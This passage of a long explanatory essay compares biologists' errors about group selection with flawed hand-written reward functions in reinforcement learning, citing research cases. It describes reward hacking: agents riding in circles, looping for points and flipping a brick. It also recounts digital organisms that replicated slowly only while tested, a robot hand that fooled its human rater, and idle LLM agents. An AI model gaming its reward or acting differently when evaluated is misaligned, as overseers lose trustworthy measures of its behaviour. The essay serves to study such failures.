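Yudkowsky's argument also depends on people preferring the *pleasant* purpose, which the true-or-false statements in these experiments do not test. A general taste for purposes would make both "beetles eat eggs in order to keep their numbers down" and "starlings gather in order to gauge their numbers" attractive. Even the link with anthropomorphism is weak. In the online study, people who agreed with statements such as "I sometimes feel that the sea can be angry" accepted more unwarranted purposes, but the correlation was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

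### What the biologists had read and seen

A bias that everybody shares cannot by itself explain why two British ornithologists, Lack and Wynne-Edwards, reached opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Historians have looked at differences in the books biologists read, the animals they studied and the ideas of their teachers.

Borrello's *Evolutionary restraints* (2010) places Wynne-Edwards in a long line of thinkers. It begins with Darwin and has a chapter on social insects, superorganisms and mutual aid before it reaches him. "Mutual aid" was the Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin's name for cooperation among animals, which he thought at least as important as competition. Borrello's article *The rise, fall and resurrection of group selection* traces the idea of group selection to Darwin's suggestion that moral instincts evolved "for the good of the community". *The State of Nature*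 (1992), by the historian Gregg Mitman, connects the Chicago ecologists' interest in cooperation with their social ideals. Allee, for example, was a Quaker and a pacifist.

These histories only partly contradict Yudkowsky. If Allee's pacifism helped him notice cooperation, a human preference influenced the science. But a student who learned from the 1949 textbook that selection acts on "population units" could have expected restraint without finding it beautiful. The student would have made the common scientific mistake of accepting a respectable theory that turned out to be mostly wrong.

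The biologists also had observations to explain. One reader of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* remarked that elephants, lions and people have few young at a time, while spiders and frogs have a great many, so something seems to hold some species back. Individual selection can explain the difference, but the explanation takes some working out. Around 1950, most ecologists treated births as constant and used only deaths to explain why populations stop growing. Lidicker (2020), in *Reproductive adaptations to high densities in social mammals*, credits the American researcher John B. Calhoun with a major part in correcting this view. Anyone who followed the work on crowded mammals in the 1950s had some reason to think that animals adjust their breeding to their numbers.

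Some of the field evidence was misleading. Ecologists who saw green vegetation around a dense population of voles or lemmings tended to conclude that food was not limiting its numbers. In one well-known study, lemmings at their peak had eaten at most about 24% of the standing plants, but much of the rest may not have been suitable food. Wynne-Edwards was among those who discounted hunger on such grounds. A biologist with no attachment to the idea of harmony in nature could have made the same mistake, and it made his theory look more necessary than it was.

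*What Values May an AI Learn?* repeats Yudkowsky's statement that "there was no empirical evidence to start with". There was evidence that social behaviour or crowding could limit breeding, so the statement is fair only if it means evidence that animals gave up surviving offspring for the group.

The end of Wynne-Edwards's career is harder to interpret. In 1978 he conceded that no credible model supported his theory, but in 1986 he published it again. *Evolution through group selection*, a review of the 1986 book, quotes him as writing that D. S. Wilson's 1975 model "was enough to get me started on this book". Yudkowsky could take this as a clear case of keeping a conclusion and replacing the argument for it. But Wynne-Edwards also told his readers that they needed to follow "a particular path of experience", meaning twenty years of research on red grouse. A scientist who is convinced of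 a fact but lacks a mechanism for it will naturally try again when a new mechanism is proposed. Alfred Wegener was right that continents move before anyone knew the mechanism. Wynne-Edwards was probably wrong, but we cannot tell from his persistence alone whether he kept to the theory because he found it aesthetically appealing or because of what he had observed in grouse.

### "Massively obvious in retrospect"

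Yudkowsky calls the outcome of Wade's experiment "massively obvious in retrospect", and writes that biologists who had calmly tried to predict it would have thought of cannibalism long before restraint. The second claim is about what biologists could have foreseen, and people who already know a result are poor judges of how predictable it was.

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students 150-word accounts of real but unfamiliar events. One described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Others read the same account with one more sentence stating how the war had ended. Fischhoff assigned the endings at random, so three of these four groups read a false one. The figures for the English-speaking students, in groups of 20, are:

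| Outcome | Probability given by students told no ending | Probability given by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the test six times, using four events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Hebrew-speaking students who were told that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution than did students who were told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, but they could not fully set it aside.

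Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three. A 2021 study with 890 participants repeated the second experiment and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but two lower-profile attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed to reproduce it. So the effect may be less dependable than the figure of 24 out of 24 suggests.

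In a blog post called *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky describes the Gurkha study and warns that people who know an answer vastly overestimate how obvious it was. Yet the beetle story resembles the false endings that Fischhoff gave some groups, because it seemed obvious in retrospect but was partly untrue. The low line's adults were on average no more cannibalistic than the control adults, and the detail about female larvae appears to be a mistake.

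### Who knew that flour beetles eat their eggs

Biologists were writing about egg-eating in flour beetles by 1956. Ho and Dawson (1966), in *Egg Cannibalism by Tribolium Larvae*, compared two species and found that *T. castaneum*, the one Wade later used, was much more cannibalistic. Dawson (1968), in *Xenocide, Suicide, and Cannibalism in Flour Beetles*, discussed how selecting this species for fast development affected its cannibalism. So eight years before Wade's first paper, a specialist had treated cannibalism as a trait that artificial selection could change. Ziegler, Mertz and colleagues (1974), in *The Cannibalism of Eggs by Tribolium Larvae*, mention an "extensive literature" and list seven summaries of it.

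Thomas Park, who co-wrote that 1974 paper, worked at the University of Chicago, where Wade ran his experiment. Park had also written the 1949 ecology textbook with Allee, so a biologist could evidently be sympathetic to selection among populations and still know cannibal beetles well. Wynne-Edwards had considered cannibalism too. His 1962 book has a chapter on socially induced mortality that includes it among the ways crowded populations lose members. This counts against Yudkowsky's reply that the idea did not occur to the group selectionists, although restraint was the outcome Wynne-Edwards emphasized.

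For the beetles, knowing the animal would have helped more than being detached. Even a romantic who had read Dawson would have considered cannibalism, while an unsentimental person who knew nothing about *Tribolium* would have had no reason to think egg-eating more likely than slow growth or small clutches. Detachment still matters, because people who are satisfied with restraint as an answer may never read Dawson.

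An experiment could test whether people fail to predict cannibalism because they lack knowledge or because optimism leads them to overlook unpleasant outcomes. Researchers could describe Wade's procedure to flour-beetle specialists and other biologists, none of whom know the result, and ask them to list what might evolve. If only the specialists name cannibalism, the others lacked knowledge. Slow development would be a useful comparison, because it also reduces the number of adults but is neither noble nor repellent. If people overlook it as often as they overlook cannibalism, their lists are short for some reason other than taste.

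### Three separate errors

The usual story of the group selectionists' failure combines errors that people can make independently.

| Error | How it looks | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong level of selection | Taking a trait's benefit to the group as the reason it evolved, as the 1949 textbook did with clutch size | Showing that individual selection explains the trait, as Lack did |
| Wrong strength of selection | Seeing that group and individual interests conflict, but overrating the group's influence, as Wynne-Edwards did | Calculating how much groups must differ, and measuring how much they do |
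| Too short a list of outcomes | Assuming that group selection, if strong enough, would produce restraint | Making group selection strong and seeing what evolves |

Wade's low line is relevant to the short list of expected outcomes, because he selected whole vials for small size and got several outcomes. It doesn't show how strong group selection is among wild starlings or grouse, which depends on how often their groups die out and how much the groups differ from one another. The control line is relevant to the question of which level selection acts on, because its females came to lay fewer eggs when others were present, without any selection among vials.

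Anthropomorphic optimism explains the short list better than it explains the other errors. Biologists could have overrated group selection without any special psychological bias. Before the models of the 1960s and 1970s, hardly anyone had worked out how large the differences between groups would have to be, and intuition is a poor guide to this. The textbook's error about levels may have been little more than a habit that nobody had yet challenged.

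An outcome's appeal to people is not evidence for or against it. Avoiding optimism therefore does not guarantee a complete list of possible outcomes. Yudkowsky replaced one attractive outcome with one ugly one, but the beetles produced several. In Kerr's phage experiment, restraint did evolve when the viruses could not travel far.

A better way to list the possible routes to a small population is to start from the selection criterion. Any trait that affects the number of adults in a vial, from the number of eggs to the speed of development, is a possible route if it varies among the beetles and is heritable. This method identifies all the routes Wade found without assuming that beetles are selfless or selfish, but it doesn't predict their proportions.

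## Reward functions written by hand and the behaviour they produced

Wynne-Edwards had to infer what natural selection favours. An engineer who writes a reward function by hand chooses the selection criterion and can read it, which should make the result of training easier to predict. But in four well-known cases, involving a simulated bicycle, a boat in a video game, a robot arm and a population of self-copying programs, engineers wrongly assumed that the policy that earned the most reward would also do the job. These cases show which of the three errors (wrong level, wrong strength, too short a list of outcomes) people still make when they know the criterion exactly.

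### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. A program that starts by acting at random will almost never reach a distant goal, so it can practise for a very long time without earning a reward. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a description of the first experiments. The program got a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

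On each lap, the bicycle would earn reward for coming 40 to 100 metres closer to a distant goal, and then go back without penalty. The designers' list of outcomes left out a route that repeatedly approaches the goal without reaching it.

Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve both problems, but Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complained that the reinforcement-learning approach had taken 1,700 practice rides and still produced a controller that could not ride in a straight line. His own controller used only two artificial neurons. Reinforcement learning has since improved, and *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that balances a simulated bicycle and follows circles, slaloms and lane changes at 2 to 7 metres per second.

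A smaller example shows how many points an agent can earn by going in circles. Suppose the agent starts five steps from a goal and gets 1 point for each step toward it, nothing for a step away, and 10 points for reaching it. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps.

| Route | Steps nearer | Steps away | Points for steps | Points for arriving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
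| Straight to the goal | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Back and forth, arriving on step 99 | 52 | 47 | 52 | 10 | 62 |
| Back and forth, never arriving | 52 | 48 | 52 | 0 | 52 |

No route earns more than 62 points. Raising the bonus for arriving wouldn't stop the agent from dawdling, because the dawdling agent also collects the bonus and stays 47 points ahead. Subtracting more than half a point per step would work, since each extra point takes two steps to earn.

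The best route also depends on the discount factor, γ. Most reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward by γ for every step the agent has to wait for it. If we remove the 100-step limit, the agent does best by going straight to the goal when γ is 0.95, but by walking up to the goal and stepping back and forth beside it forever when γ is 0.96.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add shaping rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. A step from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra reward of

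*F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

In the example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting (γ = 1), a step nearer earns 1 and a step away now earns −1. The extra rewards around a loop add up to zero because the steps nearer and the steps away cancel out. The extra rewards total 5 on any route from the starting point to the goal.

With discounting, the sum over three steps is

*[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)*

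Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential at the goal is zero, every route that gets there earns the same extra amount, −Φ(*s*₀), and so does a route that never ends, because its last term shrinks towards zero. Adding the same amount to every policy's return doesn't change which policy is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result and describes the full set of changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

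The ideal potential would be the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible from then on. The learner would then only have to look one step ahead, because the best action would always score zero and any worse action would score less. A designer who knew those totals would hardly need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can be enough. In one of the 1999 tests, an agent crossed a grid on which its moves went as intended about 80% of the time, and the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a simple learner, adding such rewards has the same effect as using the potential as its initial estimate of each state's value. The learner can correct a bad initial estimate through experience, whereas the bicycle agent kept earning reward for riding in circles.

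The method preserves whatever the original reward favours, including its mistakes. In the example without discounting, the direct route and the 99-step route now both earn 15. The shaping no longer favours dawdling, but the agent still has no reason to hurry, because the original reward is 10 whenever it arrives. With γ = 0.99, the arrival reward is worth 9.6 to an agent that arrives on step 5 and 3.7 to one that arrives on step 99, so the direct route earns more.

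A time limit can also break the guarantee. An agent that runs out of time one step from the goal has earned 4 points of shaping, and one that runs out five steps away has earned none, though the original reward treats both as failures. Neither problem is a reason to prefer the bicycle's kind of shaping, but a designer whose original reward is wrong needs a different remedy.

### The boat in the lagoon

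The AI company OpenAI used such a reward in 2016 to train an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, states that OpenAI had expected a high score to go with finishing the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

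The 1949 ecology textbook made the error about levels by equating what is good for a population with what selection favours in individuals, and OpenAI similarly equated winning the race with scoring points. People who play to win usually score well too, so ordinary play would not have revealed the difference.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents the race as a case of bad shaping, in which points for targets changed the best policy. In OpenAI's account, though, the game's score was the whole reward. Potential-based shaping would not have fixed the problem, because there was no separate reward for finishing the race that it could have preserved.

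OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human players, who nearly all try to finish, or from people's ratings of its attempts. Ratings can also be exploited. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person judging it.

### The brick that was upside down

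In a project at DeepMind, another AI company, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on a second one. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave the arm a reward of 0.125 when its fingers reached the brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the brick was stacked. Where they list these rewards, they write that such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

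While they were designing these rewards, the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. They explain that the reward for grasping used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues give a slightly different version, in which the reward increased with the height of the brick's bottom face. In either version, flipping the brick raises its underside without the agent having to hold it. Like the bicycle's designers, the team considered too few ways to earn the reward, and in this case the published table contains the assumption that led them to overlook the others.

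Popov and colleagues report two other failures. In one, the arm learned a grip that was no use for stacking. In the other, it held the brick but did not stack it, because it would have lost the reward for grasping before it got the reward for stacking. The published figures suggest that this second failure was not reward hacking, because the reward function favoured stacking. Holding the brick for all 150 steps of a run would earn 37.5, or at most 75 with a further bonus for bringing it near the second brick, while policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100. The agent had probably got stuck, since any small change towards stacking would have reduced its reward at first.

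The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials with random starting positions. The team also trained the arm without shaping, rewarding it only for a finished stack. It learned nothing when every run began with both bricks on the table, but it learned the whole task within a million steps when runs began at random points along successful attempts by an already trained controller. The designers' guidance now came from the starting positions instead of the reward function, so it could not change what counted as success.

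Six years later, *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2023) described real robot arms that learned to stack objects of different shapes from camera images alone, without a simulator or human demonstrations.

### Programs that replicated slowly during the test

The case most like selection for restraint is an experiment on evolution inside a computer, described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for space. He wanted to know how they evolve to withstand a high mutation rate. Faster replication would have confused the results, so he had the system pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant replicated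 in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

Ofria expected replication rates to stop rising. The rates stayed level at first and then climbed. He had used the same inputs in every test, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They survived the test by "playing dead" and replicated quickly everywhere else.

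Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the inputs in the main environment, so organisms could not tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms replicated faster if they carried out certain computing tasks, and some now did so only part of the time. One that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. If it then replicated only 10% faster than its rivals, its descendants would make up for that risk in about eight generations, because the advantage continued after the single test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

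Wade's slow-growing beetles, which were too young to be counted, were a milder version of this. But slow growth put an individual beetle at a disadvantage, whereas individual selection favoured those of Ofria's organisms that replicated fast outside the test.

Ofria made two of the three errors. He underestimated how strongly selection for fast replication would continue between tests, much as Wynne-Edwards underestimated selection within groups. He also did not consider that an organism might replicate slowly only during a test. He did not make the third error, confusing the levels, since he set up the test because he knew that competition favoured fast replicators.

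His first repair failed because it also relied on a forecast of what the optimizer would produce. The same thing happened to Peter Krcah, who bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that did not move. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures now did nearly ten times better than before. Each was a heavy head on a long pole, and it kicked its foot off the ground and toppled over, which swung the foot high into the air.

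### What a list of failures leaves out

We can't work out from these stories how often reward functions fail, because nobody counted the ones that caused no trouble. Lehman and colleagues asked mailing lists for anecdotes about surprises, so a researcher whose first attempt had worked as planned had nothing to send. They then chose 32 "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. Krakovna and colleagues built a list of about 60 examples from earlier lists and from contributions, which favours stories that people already liked telling. In its post about the burning boat, OpenAI writes of imperfect proxies that "Often this works well".

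The stories also change as people retell them. This happened to the story of the beetle experiment, and the boat and brick stories already have two versions each. Lehman and colleagues took first-hand accounts, fact-checked their collection, and warn readers about hindsight bias. Still, a good list of failures helps people think of more ways a new reward function might go wrong.

### Nine proxies and stronger optimizers

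Finding out when proxies cause trouble requires counting the harmless ones too. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxies for tasks in four simulated settings. They trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents by a "true" reward that the agents never received. They also varied the agents' capability, mostly by changing the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

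| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
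| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | |
| Video game | Added penalty for shooting | No | |
| Diabetes | Medical risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The third row shows how a more capable agent can do worse. The agent controlled some of the cars on a highway on-ramp, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge.

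A hypothetical example shows how stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and slow to 28 when another car merges at 25. The average speed of the 20 cars is then 27.85. If the merging car instead stops and never finishes its trip, the other 19 stay at 30 and the average is 28.5.

In four of the five bad cases, the change came suddenly as networks grew, meaning between one tested size and the next. The larger network had found a different kind of policy, and someone who extended the trend from the smaller networks would have missed it. The team later tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tried did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task, though the tests used only 10 to 23 trained policies per proxy.

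Checking whether the proxy and the true reward were usually correlated would not have been enough either. The two were positively correlated in most of the cases the researchers examined, even in trained agents that had sacrificed true reward for proxy reward. The correlation was weaker after training than at the start, as one would expect if training searches for situations in which the two differ.

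Two of the five failures depend on what counts as the true reward. In the diabetes task, larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. This counts as a failure because Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but they lost points for political cost. Many patients and health ministers would prefer these results, though the traffic failures are harder to excuse.

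In the video game, putting too little weight on smooth movement did no damage as networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent for longer with what appears to be the same proxy, its true reward rose and then fell. With the proxy that penalized shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the ordinary game, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane parked at the start.

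*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* gives mathematical conditions under which a change of policy can raise one reward while lowering another. If the agent may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, this is always possible when the two reward functions rank policies differently and neither is constant. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, some imperfect proxies are safe. This suggests why a proxy can work for years with weak agents and fail with a stronger one that can carry out more policies. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the harmful change, and larger networks didn't find it in four of Pan's nine cases.

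### How experts write rewards

The nine proxies were deliberately flawed. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write their own reward functions. Most were doctoral students, and each had an hour.

The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and had to be fed for as many of them as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and on every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent was fed and 0 otherwise would have been enough, and every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one of the participants still shaped their rewards.

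Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 favoured the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 still did so when food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants wrote a reward function that failed to describe the task.

One participant gave a reward of 1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, 0.5 when only one need was met, and −0.05 when neither was. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. By comparison, on a lucky trip to the food, the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way, eats for ten steps until thirst returns, and walks back hungry and thirsty.

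| Distance between food and water | Points for the trip | Points for drinking instead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 11.35 in 16 steps | 8 |
| 9 steps | 14.05 in 28 steps | 14 |

On a nine-step trip, the agent has only about a 39% chance of arriving before thirst returns, and even then the trip is barely worthwhile. The best policy is therefore to stand at the water, hungry, until time runs out. The same participant had said during the session that rewarding an agent for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

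Booth and colleagues traced most of these mistakes to one habit. In 83% of the sessions, the participant ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave them matching numbers. This can fail even though being fed and not thirsty is the best situation, because a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. A mediocre situation that can go on forever may earn more total reward than a good one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. Hamilton avoided the same mistake with his wasps by counting grandchildren.

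Trial and error did not reliably lead participants to a good reward function. They tried about four on average, and the food and water moved at random each time they trained a new agent, so a participant could easily see only the easy layouts. Among the 22 who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded one that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad definition of a mistake, because the final choice may have suited the participant's own algorithm best. But it shows how closely people fit a reward function to the algorithm they are using.

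Separate experiments without human participants support this. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned the task with each one. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (a correlation of 0.07). Of 24 practitioners surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function.

The 53% comes from one small puzzle with a tempting subgoal, so it is not a failure rate for reward functions in general. Engineers with more than an hour would probably catch some of these errors. But real tasks have far more than four situations to assign numbers to, and often no agreed measure of success to check the results against. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox later listed shaping, trial-and-error design and discounting as three separate ways to get the wrong behaviour.

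*Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward function misspecified when the policy the agent finds does not meet the user's expectations. This can happen because the user has false beliefs about the agent or a limited ability to work out what follows from a reward. The Lego team had the first problem, because they believed that only a held brick could be 3 centimetres up. Booth's participants had the second, since they knew all the rules of the grid but didn't add up the points. The paper also describes cases in which no single reward function would produce what the user expects both in the world the user imagines and in the world where the agent acts. Its algorithm therefore uses the written reward as a clue to the user's intentions and queries the user for more information.

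## Rewarding each agent or rewarding the group

When several learners share a resource, the designer has to decide whether to reward each one for its own results or for the group's. Muir faced a similar choice between judging single hens and judging whole cages. If the resource regrows only when some of it is left, Wynne-Edwards's question also arises of whether the users will hold back. In the best-known experiment, agents rewarded individually did not learn to hold back. They stopped exhausting the resource only after they learned to keep each other away from it.

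### Twelve agents and a field of apples

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents in a simulated field and rewarded each one for the apples it picked. Apples grew back faster if other apples remained nearby.

| Apples left within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
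| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

A run lasts 1,000 steps, and a patch that agents have picked bare stays bare until the next run. An agent training alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples for the patch to recover. With twelve agents, each has less reason to leave apples. Suppose leaving one apple leads to *B* more apples later, and every agent is equally likely to pick them. An agent that leaves an apple gives up one and gets back *B*/12 on average, so it gains only if *B* is more than 12.

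The agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing earned nothing and cost only time. Each agent learned separately, and the researchers tracked the group with four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it is 1 when all agents collect the same amount.
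- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. It is about 500 if they harvest steadily and much lower if they strip the field early.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are in play rather than removed by the beam.

For about the first 900 runs the agents were clumsy, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to the highest it would reach. Then the agents became good at finding apples and stripped the field about halfway through each run. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 runs efficiency and sustainability began to recover, and eventually rose slightly above their original levels.

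### What the agents learned in place of restraint

The beam caused the recovery. Agents learned that removing a rival left more apples for themselves, and they fired more and more often. With some agents always removed, fewer harvested at any time and the apples could regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the field before the run ended.

In another test, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while they stripped most of the remaining map. The owner collected more apples than the others did. It left some apples on the ground because it would get the ones that grew later, so it gave up nothing for the group. Territorial grouse likewise limit how many birds breed on a moor without any owner making a sacrifice.

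Walls made it easier for agents to exclude others and made the results less equal. On maps whose regions had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance took most of the apples for a long time. When one region was also richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

The agents also fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent that used the beam did better than one that didn't, whatever the others were doing, so each had an incentive to use it. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not use it. Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to achieve sustainable use of a shared resource, but their results support this only for agents that can exclude each other from the resource.

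### Rewarding an agent for what others collect

A designer can also change the incentive directly, by rewarding each agent partly for what the others collect. In the model used earlier for animals, restraint costs an individual *c* and would give every member of the group *b* if all of them held back. When one agent in a group of *n* starts to hold back, its own reward changes by *b*/*n* − *c*, and the others together gain (*n* − 1)*b*/*n*. If the designer adds *w* times the others' rewards to each agent's own, holding back pays when

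*c/b < [1 + w(n − 1)]/n*

With *w* = 0, the limit is 1/*n*, the same as for animals in randomly formed groups. With *w* = 1, the limit is 1, so restraint is favored whenever it benefits the group as a whole. With *w* = 0.5 and twelve agents, it is about 0.54. The weight *w* plays exactly the same role here as relatedness among group members does in the biological condition.

This works in animals only if they share genes, but a designer can set *w* to any value for agents that have nothing in common. Learning within a lifetime also differs from selection because a learner compares its own results under different behaviour, while selection compares an animal with its neighbours. The neighbours' success matters to a learner only if it affects the learner's reward. A learner surrounded by restrained neighbours therefore won't learn restraint if they would hold back whatever it did.

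### The agent that lets others work

The simplest way to set *w* to 1 is to give every agent the team's total reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* with pairs of agents in small mazes. In one task, the first agent scores 10 points for the team by eating an apple and loses 10 by eating a lemon, while the second scores or loses only 1. Lemons block the way to the apples. The team does best if the second agent eats the lemons and leaves the apples to its partner. If the second agent earned only its own points, it would lose a point for every lemon and gain nothing from its partner's apples.

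An agent can't easily tell which part of a shared reward it caused. If twelve agents contribute independently and their contributions vary equally, each accounts for only a twelfth of the variation in the total. An agent may then learn to repeat a useless action because a teammate happened to score at the same time.

Shared reward can also produce what Sunehag and colleagues call a "lazy agent". They give the example of two soccer players who learn from the number of goals their team scores, where one becomes the better scorer. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. In their experiments, a single network that controlled both agents sometimes learned to use one and leave the other idle. A lazy agent gets the same reward as its partner, and both would get more if it learned to help. This makes it different from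 the cheats that worried biologists, such as the aggressive mouse in Maynard Smith's haystack, which does better than its timid neighbours.

To fix this, they had the network estimate the team's future reward as a sum of one term per agent, each calculated from what that agent has observed and done. Training adjusts the terms until the sum predicts the team reward, and each agent then chooses the action that makes its own term largest. In a task of carrying items through a maze, one agent's term rose just before it delivered an item, although the reward didn't indicate which agent had delivered it. Across seven tasks, this method did much better than separate learners or one network choosing both agents' actions. The lazy agent still appeared in a hard version of the carrying task, with one narrow corridor, unless the two agents shared network weights.

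Lazy agents have also appeared in teams of language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a mathematics system in which one agent plans, another works out the steps, and both earn the same reward for a correct final answer. After training, the second agent often returned a blank or repeated the plan, and the pair's score on a set of problems had fallen from 75.0 to 74.4.

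Part of the cause was that the training algorithm divides each run's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both reach the right answer, each turn of the shorter run counts twice as much. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so the algorithm reinforced them. The selection criterion therefore included a preference for short conversations that was not visible in the reward function. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so Zhang and colleagues also gave credit to steps that influenced the next one.

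Rewarding visible teamwork can cause the opposite problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes coordinating agents that earn a bonus for working in parallel and so start helpers that have nothing useful to do.

### Selecting rewards by the group's results

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined individual learning with selection among groups. Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games. One, Harvest, resembled the apple field. In the other, Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents left the field to clean a water supply, which earned them no reward.

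Each agent learned from its own apples plus an extra reward, which a very small neural network calculated from how well all five players had recently done. These reward networks evolved rather than learning during play. The researchers copied the more successful ones with small random changes. They varied how they formed the groups and whose success counted.

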